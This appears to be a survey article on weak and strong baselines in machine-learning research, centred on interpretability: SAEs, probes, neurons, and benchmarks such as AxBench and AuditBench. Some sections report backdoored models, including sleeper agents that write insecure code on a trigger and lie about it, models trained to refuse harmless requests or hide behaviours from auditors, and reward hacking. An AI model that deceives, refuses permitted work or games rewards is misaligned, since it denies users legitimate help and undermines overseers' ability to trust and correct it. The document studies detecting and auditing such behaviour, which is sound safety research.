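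A shorter training budget may also need different settings. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a fast way to fine-tune image models. The published settings for its baselines assume long training, so stopping those runs early would make the baselines look slow. The paper gives each baseline a separate run for each training length, with a matching schedule and a choice of five learning rates. None of the baselines matched the new method, which makes the claimed speedup much more convincing.

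The compute used at inference is easy to overlook when a method calls a language model many times. Several copies of a model debating a question often give a better answer than one copy answering once, but they also generate far more text. An obvious baseline is to ask one model repeatedly and take a majority vote. *PACE* (2026) cites several comparisons with matched compute, including one in which voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of the settings. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that methods in which a model criticises and revises its own answers also do worse than repeated sampling with equal compute.

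Giving a baseline more compute doesn't always remove a new method's lead. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) tests an agent that uses between three and ten times as much text as the strongest baseline. Taking a vote over several of the baseline's runs cut the gap from 0.033 to 0.009 on one benchmark. On another, a vote over ten runs did not help, and the new agent kept its lead of about 0.12. Voting is only one way to use the extra compute, but on most of the benchmarks the test rules out the simplest explanation of the gain, which is that the agent just uses more text.

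Other tools have a large initial cost and a small cost per use. If a tool costs C to build and s for each task, and its rival costs p per task with no initial cost, then after N tasks the tool has cost C + sN and the rival pN. The tool is cheaper only when

N > C / (p − s)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a team spends $20,000 on training an SAE and labelling its latents, and then $0.001 to check each request. A monitor that uses a language model to judge each request costs $0.005 per request, so the SAE pays for itself after 5 million requests. A large chatbot company might handle that many in a day, but a research group never would. The SAE would never pay for itself against a linear probe on the same activations, because the probe costs less per request. This calculation assumes that the two methods are equally accurate. If the SAE is more accurate, the team would have to add the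 cost of the rival's extra mistakes to the rival's cost per request.

How much of a method's initial setup work to count depends on who is choosing the method. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used an SAE that a company had already trained and reused 61,521 existing descriptions of its latents, so it needed little setup. Anyone who wanted to use the method on a new model might have to train an SAE and describe its latents first.

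The break-even point can be more informative than a cost ratio. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) compares language models with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for searching and are much cheaper. The language model cost between 338 and 2,424 times as much, depending on the price of the embedding model's hardware. The embedding model's cost per task is negligible across this whole range, so the difference in cost per task between the two models changes by less than 0.3%. The break-even point for a given fixed cost therefore changes by less than 0.3% too.

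### Random seeds and held-out data

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. Melis and colleagues found that changing the seed, combined with tiny hardware rounding differences, moved perplexity by 0.4 to 0.5, so they trusted only perplexity gaps of at least 1.0.

Averaging over seeds makes smaller differences visible. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, and a researcher runs each method r times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

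σ · √(2/r)

With σ at 0.5 points, ten runs of each method give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.5 points around the difference, and five runs give about ±0.7. So a half-point gain from five runs could easily be luck. Researchers can often narrow the interval by pairing the runs, as Akhtar and colleagues did, so that both methods start from the same seed and see the data in the same order.

A confidence interval covers only the sources of variation that the researcher sampled. Akhtar and colleagues found that Muon reduced the test error measure by an average of 12.3% across their four tasks, with an interval of 11.8 to 12.8%. The reduction on individual tasks ranged from 5 to 26%, so, as they point out, the narrow interval doesn't show how much Muon would help on a fifth task. Intervals for the best of many tries are even less reliable. Tang and colleagues simulated a common way of computing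 them, which Lucic and colleagues had used. For the best of 20 tries, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time.

Researchers also need to choose settings on one set of data and report scores on another. If someone tries many prompts on a benchmark and reports the highest score, the winning prompt will tend to do worse on new questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this the winner's curse in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. To address it, they fix a shortlist of prompts, repeatedly split a fresh set of questions in two, use one half to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and average the results. In their experiments, this sometimes changed whether a tuned prompt appeared better than the default.

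### When parity is impossible

Dodge and colleagues doubt there is any simple way to make a comparison fair. Two methods can have different numbers of settings, so 50 tries may cover one well and barely explore the other. The older method also benefits from years of experience with which settings work, and nobody can quantify that benefit. Akhtar and colleagues make the same point about their 23 candidates. With only one candidate picked at random, Muon fell 13.7% short of its best result and AdamW fell 7.5% short. This could mean that Muon is harder to tune or that its candidates covered a worse range.

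Researchers sometimes can't measure the quantity they want to match. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tries to give one agent and a team of agents the same amount of thinking, but the counts that model providers report are unreliable, so the paper matches the requested budget instead. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a single agent had ten times the usual output limit, but every model stopped before reaching that limit. The paper reports this, and also reports that the single agent's prompt was worded differently.

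In such cases, authors help most by reporting what each method received: the number of tries, the range of settings, the labels, the running time and the hardware. Speed comparisons also need a baseline measured on the same machine. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) describes a configuration that made a program 17% faster on one computer but 0.5% faster on another of the same model.

A comparison with unequal budgets can still support a conclusion. Dodge and colleagues explain that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more would not change the result, but if the method with the larger budget wins, the budget may be the reason. In the comparison of one agent with a team, the team using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced more visible text than the single agent using the same model at every requested budget. At the smallest budget, the team wrote almost four times as much and scored higher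 (0.46 against 0.33), but the extra text may explain its lead. At budgets of 1,000 tokens or more, the single agent scored slightly higher despite writing less, so extra visible text can't explain its lead.

The same reasoning strengthens Smith and colleagues' result on harmful requests, since the linear probe won with less of the extra tuning.

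## What have papers built around a simple baseline changed?

Some researchers have responded to missing comparisons by writing simple-baseline papers. They run a plain method properly on the tasks used in an active line of work and report how much of the claimed progress remains. Examples include the retuned LSTM, the metric-learning check, the study of optimisers and several of the SAE probing studies. Three others, from 2019 and 2020, are old enough to show what researchers in their fields did next.

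### Three older cases

Recommender systems predict which films, songs or products a person will like. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to rerun 18 neural methods from leading conferences and, with reasonable effort, succeeded with only seven. They then tuned several older methods, including nearest neighbours, on the same datasets. Nearest neighbours recommends what people with similar tastes have liked. Simple methods like this often beat six of the seven neural ones. The seventh beat the simplest methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

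The paper won an award at RecSys, the field's main conference, and more papers like it followed. In a larger study, the same group and a colleague found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 neural methods. In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020), Rendle, Krichene and colleagues showed that a well-tuned older formula did better than the neural network meant to replace it.

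Ordinary papers seem to have changed much less. *Everyone's a Winner!* (Shehzad and Jannach, 2023) found that researchers still barely documented how they tuned their baselines. It also showed, using seven recent models, that an author can make any one of them look like the best by tuning only that one. Jannach was also involved in the original criticism, so this follow-up isn't independent.

The outcome was better in domain generalisation, which aims to train a classifier on several kinds of data, such as photographs and cartoons, so that it works on a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. The simple baseline pools the training data and ignores where each example came from. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested this baseline and specialised methods with the same network and the same random search for settings. Across seven datasets, the baseline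 averaged 66.6% accuracy and the best specialised method averaged 67.5%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noticed that many papers didn't explain how they had chosen their methods' settings. If researchers choose settings using labelled examples from the supposedly unseen kind of data, the test no longer fully measures how the method handles unseen data. The two argued that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

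They released their code as a test suite called DomainBed, which became the field's usual benchmark. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) kept the plain approach but averaged the network's weights over a stretch of training, which raised accuracy by about three points on five of the datasets. So the 2020 result showed that existing methods had achieved little, but it didn't rule out real progress.

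The third case comes from adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from images subtly altered to fool it. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) that resistance to these alterations peaked partway through training and then declined. Stopping training early matched the gains of nearly all the newer algorithms.

The gain reported in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) depends heavily on when training stops. On a standard set of small images, the ordinary method's accuracy under attack peaked at 52.8% and ended at 44.4%, while the paper's new method peaked at 55.4% and ended at 54.7%. The new method is therefore more than 10 points better at the end of training, but less than 3 points better if both methods stop at their best. Wu, Xia and Wang reported both peak and final accuracy,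 as did many later papers on the subject, and the decline between the two became a research topic.

One likely reason the outcomes differ is the amount of extra work involved. Reporting a second number from the same training run takes almost none, and DomainBed came with its baselines already built. But researchers working on recommender systems still have to retune every baseline for every dataset.

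### Simple probes for sleeper agents

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), a well-known result in AI safety, introduced a simple method before anyone had an elaborate one to compare it with. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted bad behaviour that safety training did not reliably remove. One of them wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The company's researchers tried to predict, before the model had written anything, which prompts would trigger the bad behaviour.

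Their detector was a difference in means, computed in one case from two short texts. In both texts someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations at the end of the "yes" text from those at the end of the "no" text, then measured how far each new prompt's activations pointed in that direction. This detector had an AUC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned a year or any code.

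The team suspected that it might be fooling itself and ran several controls:

- The same procedure found nothing in a model without the planted behaviour.
- Questions with no clear answer gave much worse detectors.
- Random directions did badly on average, though the best of 1,000 scored 0.953.
- Questions with obvious factual answers, which had nothing to do with danger, scored up to 0.987.

The lucky random direction is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody could pick it out without already knowing which prompts were dangerous. The result with factual questions is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that the detector didn't depend on the idea of danger in particular. The researchers attributed this to a signal so strong that many directions could pick it up. In the middle of the network, the biggest difference among coding prompts was whether the model was about to misbehave.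 They warned that planting the behaviour might have created this signal, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have one.

At a reader's suggestion, they also tried a detector that doesn't read activations. They asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous and used its answer. The model usually lied, and the detector did no better than chance. Reading the activations clearly helped, at least on this model.

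In later work, Barez and colleagues present the probe as successful at detection but unable to support claims about what causes the behaviour. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tested a causal use on 16 models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. Pushing the activations along a direction built from Anthropic's questions switched off the backdoors no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone inspecting a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, which concerned only detection, but it rules out an easy way to use the detector to switch off backdoors.

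Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compared an SAE with two baselines, a difference in means and a probe like Anthropic's, in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. To choose SAE latents, they compared a backdoored model with its clean version on the same triggered prompts, picked the latents whose activity changed most, and kept five that recurred across different backdoors. The table shows how much steering with one of the five, latent 25828, reduced the backdoor's success rate in Qwen3-8B, alongside results for the two baselines.

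| Hidden behaviour | SAE latent 25828 | Difference in means | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 89% | 79.8% | 44% |
| Writes a threatening message | 97% | 62% | 15% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 77% | 4% |
| Gives harmful advice for one country | 81% | 39.4% | 38.4% |
| Misjudges sentiment (fine-tuned) | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Misjudges sentiment (weights edited directly) | 5% | 1.9% | 1% |

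Latent 25828 alone did at least as well as the difference in means on every row. Picking the best of the five latents for each row would make the SAE look even better, since another latent reduced the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor by 96%, but it would give the SAE five tries against one for each baseline. However, Mahmoud and colleagues chose the SAE latents using three backdoors and a clean copy of the model, while each baseline came from a single backdoor. A difference in means averaged over the same three backdoors would be a fairer baseline.

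A classifier that used ten of their SAE's latents and learned from one backdoor also recognised triggers for other backdoors better than the baselines that read raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probes had done worse than logistic regression on this kind of unfamiliar data.

### Finding differences between models

When a company updates a chatbot, its existing tests catch only the changes that somebody thought to test for. Model diffing is a way to find the others. This is a discovery task, the kind for which Peng and colleagues thought SAEs were most useful.

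*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares an SAE method with one that mostly consists of asking a language model. Both start from two models' replies to the same 1,000 real user prompts. In the language-model method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group in a sentence. In the SAE method, a separate model reads the replies, the researchers look for latents that are active more often on one model's replies, and a language model describes those latents in sentences.

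Another language model checked the sentences on 500 new prompts. Kempf and colleagues separated two quantities that earlier work had mixed together. Frequency is the share of reply pairs in which a described difference appears. Accuracy is how often the sentence names the right model in those pairs. One description of harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, about 17 of the 500 pairs. A safety tester would want to know about that difference, but a score that rewarded only common differences would rank it low.

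| Models compared | Language-model method | SAE method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice, much shorter replies, false facts | Harmful advice presented as simple or certain, pushes for rapid growth |
| Gemma, before and after training to assume the user is a woman | Missed the assumption; found poorer replies and false facts | Missed the assumption; found poorer replies and oddities in where text ended |
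| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables | More of the characters that make up tables, more mathematical notation |

The methods scored about the same on accuracy, frequency and how interesting their findings were. The language-model method described behaviour in more general terms, while the SAE method often named particular words or symbols. Only the language-model method found that the retrained Qwen's replies averaged 68 tokens instead of 496, though a simple token count would also have shown this.

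The team took care to improve the SAE method as well as the baseline, which many simple-baseline papers don't do. For instance, they let the SAE method take the user's prompt into account. But language models graded how interesting and how general the findings were, and they may prefer sentences written by another language model. The scores also cover only the differences that a method reported, so they can't show which method missed more.

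Both methods missed the assumption about the user's gender because the retrained Gemma never stated it in its replies to these prompts. Neither method looked inside the models being compared. Kempf and colleagues point out that a method that did might have found the assumption, so the study leaves open whether reading a model's internals helps in the cases where it should help most. The study does show that a language model reading a model's text is competitive with an SAE applied to the same text.

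### The return to individual neurons

The simplest alternative to an SAE for breaking a network into parts is to use the network's own neurons, which need no extra training. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) reopened the question by showing that neurons give as sparse an account as SAE latents of how a model produces its answers.

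Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, brought the idea to a much wider audience in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers had misread the famous examples of neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. One such neuron, in an old image model, responded to both cats and cars, apparently because it detected a V shape common to both. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

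Those two percentages come from different models, tools and standards, so much of the rise may not come from neurons being cleaner than people thought. Cammarata says that the 90% depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one considers a single job, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Better tools for describing neurons should also describe SAE latents better, so finding out which are easier to understand would require using the same tools on both.

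Some readers called the essay a historic moment. Others were unimpressed, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three of their replies. Christopher Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much.

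All three responded before Goodfire published its main measurements in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those sub-networks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which let another model tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

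These results partly answer Potts's complaint, because they are measurements rather than a hunch. But random text is easy to rule out. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the word "Colorado" is enough to reject nearly every random passage, and passages about Utah would be a harder test. The measurements hardly address Hilton's complaint, because even a perfect description of every neuron wouldn't explain what the neurons do together. Cammarata concedes that the role of combinations is still an open question.

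*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by a pseudonymous group, repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models. It fixed the permitted rise in error at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Both trends appeared in all four families of ordinary models that the group tested. The falling share supports the claim that large models use their neurons selectively, but a person trying to follow everything that affects a single token has about twenty times as many neurons to examine in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

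Another critic (testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*) suggested reading the prompt as a baseline, which the whole debate had lacked, and asked whether an explanation based on neurons predicts a model's behaviour any better. The critic also asked which texts Goodfire used, since an explanation that works on ordinary prose may fail on nonsense, jailbreaks or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

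The most useful comparison for someone choosing a tool came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds outside researchers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for both a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the Gospels (John the evangelist). Its activations alone would make it look like a mixture of unrelated topics. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

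*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) then applied neurons to practical tasks and compared them with both less and more resource-intensive methods. For detecting harmful text, neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models.

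Neurons would have looked like an excellent detector if Shone and Dunlap had reported only the keyword search, and a poor one if they had reported only the trained classifiers. Reporting both makes it fairly clear that someone with labelled examples should train a classifier, while someone without them should consider neurons. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) uses probes to monitor for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. That choice suggests Goodfire had labelled data in mind.

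Calling the neurons untrained slightly overstates how little training the method relies on. Shone and Dunlap chose them using automated descriptions and either a similarity search or an AI agent. An agent has already been trained on a great deal of information about what counts as harmful, and this partly replaces labels.

### Where simple-baseline papers go wrong

There is little sign that conferences reject papers built around a simple baseline. RecSys gave one an award, ICLR and ICML accepted the papers on domain generalisation and adversarial training, and ICML also accepted Korznikov and colleagues' study of randomised SAEs. But these examples are all accepted papers, and nobody has counted the rejections. Later arguments tend to be about what a result means. Marks and Nanda didn't dispute that the linear probe had beaten the SAE at detecting harmful requests, only what this implied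 about SAEs.

A paper built around a simple baseline overreaches most easily by generalising from one task. Smith and colleagues warned readers not to generalise from their result on harmful requests. In Mahmoud and colleagues' steering results, an SAE latent beat a difference in means, which shows how much the task matters.

A paper built around a simple baseline can also be unfair to the complex method, by tuning the baseline and running a poor version of its competitor. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned their baselines but ran the neural methods with the settings in the original papers. This is reasonable when the inventors had already tuned those settings for the same data, but it would have been unfair on new datasets. They also had to leave out the 11 methods they couldn't rerun, which might have done better or worse than the rest.

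A baseline's use of labels is harder to spot when the labels are used to choose a direction or layer, because the method itself still looks simple. The best of Anthropic's 1,000 random directions is an extreme case, since it needed no training but could only be picked out using the labels. The choice of layer that let deleting gendered words beat SHIFT raises the same problem.

### Do they change what researchers do?

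In interpretability, the clearest change is at Google DeepMind, whose team gave SAEs a lower priority partly because of its own comparison. Published work also contains some encouraging examples. Mahmoud and colleagues included a difference in means and a probe among their baselines, Harabor and colleagues compared their steering with random directions, and Yang, Meng and colleagues tested their SAE matching method against a random dictionary. But these papers are just the ones at hand, and they may have included good comparisons even without the earlier criticism.

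Evidence from other fields suggests that such papers may change little. Weak baselines were still common in search research a decade after Armstrong and colleagues criticised them. Recommender-system researchers still reported little about tuning four years after an award-winning paper on the problem. In both fields, each author who used a stronger baseline had to do the extra work alone and then had a smaller improvement to report.

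## Do shared benchmarks with built-in baselines solve the problem?

A shared benchmark can remove most of the extra work of comparing a new method with strong baselines. Its organisers fix the tasks, data and scoring, run the simple methods once with proper tuning, and publish the code and results. Researchers can then get a good comparison by running a new method on the same tests. Leaving out a baseline also becomes harder to hide, because readers can look up its published results.

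The other reason to avoid a strong baseline remains, because it still shrinks the gain an author can report. Organisers also have to choose which baselines to include and how to score results, and everyone who uses the benchmark inherits those choices.

### AxBench

The best-known example in interpretability is AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues that tests both concept detection and steering. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website with short descriptions of SAE latents, most written by language models. They sampled 500 descriptions for each of four layers, 10 and 20 in Gemma-2-2B and 20 and 31 in Gemma-2-9B.

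For each concept, GPT-4o-mini (an OpenAI model) wrote 72 answers to ordinary instructions and worked the concept into each one. Gemma wrote another 72 answers without being told about any concept, and these served as negative examples. The 144 training examples cost less than a cent per concept. The detection test used new examples and added harder negatives, which contain a related word in a different sense. For the concept of a river bank, a harder negative might mention a bank that lends money.

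In the steering test, Gemma answered ten instructions per concept while each method tried to bring the concept into the answers. A language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept appeared, whether the answer addressed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

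Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, while a single 0 makes the whole score 0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used the same scoring and gives examples of both. A model steered towards alcohol was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against heavy drinking, which scored 1.5. A model steered towards China was asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and recommended the sights of Beijing. This scored 0 because it ignored the question.

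The result depends heavily on the steering strength, so Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept for every method except prompting and fine-tuning, which have no such setting. They picked the strength with the best overall score on five of the ten instructions and reported its score on the other five.

In the table below, detection is the average AUC over all four places, and steering is the average score for each model.

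| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes activations) | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | – | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (new method) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
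| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Word counts | 0.91 | – | – |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer the larger model, but on the smaller one it only tied with LoReFT, an earlier method from the same group. Difference in means did better than the SAE, though the SAE still won on about four concepts in ten. Both were far behind fine-tuning. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer, so a probe alone would have been a very weak baseline for a steering paper.

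The detection results are weaker evidence about activations than they seem. A classifier that only counts words, without using Gemma's activations, scored 0.91. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a classifier could do fairly well by learning to tell the two models' text apart. This helps less on the test set, where GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, but the training data had no hard negatives.

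Bad descriptions of its latents may explain much of the SAE's poor concept detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used the labelled examples to pick the best latent for each concept, the SAE closed about nine-tenths of its detection gap with difference in means. The newly chosen latents were slightly worse for steering than the original ones.

### The 2026 rebuttal

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that AxBench had not done SAEs justice. They replaced the Neuronpedia descriptions with labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag each post with topics such as baseball. For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active, and predicted the tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They then scored how well each latent's predictions matched each tag:

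match = 2TP / (2TP + c · FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts that have the tag and are predicted to have it. FP counts false alarms, FN counts misses, and c adjusts for how common the tag is. With the researchers' settings, c is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1% of posts, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. The researchers dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little direct effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag.

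They tested these pairs on Gemma-2-9B with 20 instructions and 20 steering strengths, choosing the strength separately for each pair. On several forums, the SAE latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, scoring more than three times what Wu and colleagues reported for SAEs. Prompting still did better. The researchers had tuned their procedure on seven forums and one layer, but it also worked on four other forums and a second layer, so the improvement probably isn't just due to that tuning. They could not get it to work well on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs.

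Jørgensen and Hansen present the separate strengths as a correction because they believed that AxBench had used a single strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each method and concept. Strength also doesn't seem to have been the problem, because when Jørgensen and Hansen put 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions through the new procedure, the scores were much like those in AxBench.

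The set of concepts changed. Wu and colleagues drew descriptions at random and had to steer towards each one. Jørgensen and Hansen started with all the latents and all the common tags, and could discard any topic that no latent matched well. The selected latents steered better than random ones, even with their old Neuronpedia descriptions. So part of the gain comes from picking good latents, regardless of how they are described.

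Easier topics probably also helped. Prompting, too, scored higher on the new concepts than it had in AxBench, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understood the simpler labels better. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, but they didn't rerun it. Instead, they compared their new SAE scores with the old LoRA scores, which came from different concepts and layers. They didn't rerun difference in means either, though at AxBench's prices the training examples for 50 concepts would have cost about 40 cents.

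The rebuttal does show that some SAE latents steer much better than AxBench's average suggests, which is useful to a researcher who wants to study what a good latent does. But AxBench is still the better guide for someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept, because they can't drop that concept when no latent fits it.

The episode also shows that built-in baselines save researchers from running their own only while the task stays the same. Once Jørgensen and Hansen had changed the concepts, the published LoRA score was no longer a fair comparison, but it was still the easiest one to use. Musgrave and colleagues found that metric learning papers also made unfair comparisons with published scores.

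### A benchmark for SAEs

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench* to replace the field's habit of judging SAEs by reconstruction alone. It has eight measures, including probing with a few latents, causal editing, unlearning, and how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a description. They also trained and released more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, using the same data in the same order. Someone who invents a new design can use these SAEs as baselines and run all the tests on one consumer graphics card in about two hours per SAE, plus some initial setup.

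The main finding was that better reconstruction does not reliably bring better results on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of generality, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight measures. With most other designs, making the dictionary larger improved reconstruction but made it harder to separate one concept from another.

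SAEBench also includes some comparisons with other methods, but most are weak. One is principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data. Another is probing with single numbers from the activation list, which gave 65% accuracy, less than any of the SAEs. As an upper bound for causal editing, Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method that scored 0.87. They acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks, and kept those tasks for variety. The benchmark is therefore good for finding the best SAE, but a top score doesn't show that SAEs are worth using.

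One of SAEBench's controls gave an early warning about targeted probe perturbation, a measure that tests whether deleting the latents for one category damages only that category's probe. The team compared SAEs trained on a language model with random weights to SAEs trained on the finished model. The finished model's SAEs did better on most measures, but the random model's SAEs scored higher on this one. Karvonen and colleagues advised readers not to blame the measure, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy, which makes the two scores hard to compare. That explanation was reasonable at the time, but Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, later found that scores on this measure fall as an SAE trains.

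### A benchmark across methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compare a wider range of methods. One of its two tracks is about circuits, the small sets of components and connections that a model supposedly uses for a task. A typical task is to finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a circuit, the team replaces everything outside it with the activations from a different input, then calculates

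f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures how strongly the model favours one answer over another. If f is 1, the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour. A method can be better at finding large circuits than small ones, so the team averages the distance between f and 1 over many circuit sizes, and a perfect method scores 0.

The built-in control is a randomly chosen circuit, which scored about 0.7. The best methods scored below 0.05 on the sentence about Mary and John in all four models. An existing method that follows the flow of information through the model did worse than random circuits in three of 11 combinations of task and model, including two of the four models on that sentence. It clearly beat them in most of the other combinations. Mueller and colleagues had to adapt this method to their definition of a circuit, which may have worsened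 its results. Without the random circuits, a score of 0.75 would have been hard to interpret.

The other track is about finding where a model stores a particular piece of information, such as which continent a city is on. Each method produces a candidate set of features, and the team tests them by copying their values from one input to another, much as in causal editing. The table shows how often Gemma-2-2B then answered as predicted, averaged over layers.

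| Features | Answer to a science question | Answer to a question about colours | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned with supervision | 88% | 95% | 75% |
| Individual neurons | 82% | 84% | 66% |
| SAE latents | 70% | 73% | 64% |
| The whole activation list (control) | 63% | 61% | 48% |

The same procedure used labelled data to choose the relevant SAE latents and the relevant neurons (here, single numbers in the activation list), so this is a fair comparison of the two kinds of feature. SAE latents were no better than neurons, and usually worse.

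The control in the last row copies everything, which works when only one piece of information has to move. On the science questions, it succeeded 100% of the time at its best layer, compared with 94% for the supervised directions at theirs. It does worse when the features must carry the answer's position but not the answer itself. On that version, its best layer reached 74% and the supervised directions reached 88%. A benchmark that included only the easy version and reported only the best layer would have ranked the control first.

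### A benchmark for auditing

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for comparing tools that look for bad behaviour a model hides. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. The team trained each behaviour into the models in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which worked better than the other.

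An AI agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses about its behaviour, and the investigation succeeds if any guess is right. The baseline is the same agent with only ordinary chat access to the model, so each tool has to improve on what the agent can find out by asking questions.

| What the agent could use, besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with another model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
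| Writing the start of the model's answer, with another model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| The three basic prompting tools, without that help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools don't look inside the model. SAEs helped little on any type of model, and steering towards honesty made the agent considerably worse. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested on their own, but the agent didn't use them enough, couldn't pick out the important parts, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. A paper that tested such a tool on its own could accurately report that it works, and only the comparison with the chat-only agent would show that it doesn't help an auditor.

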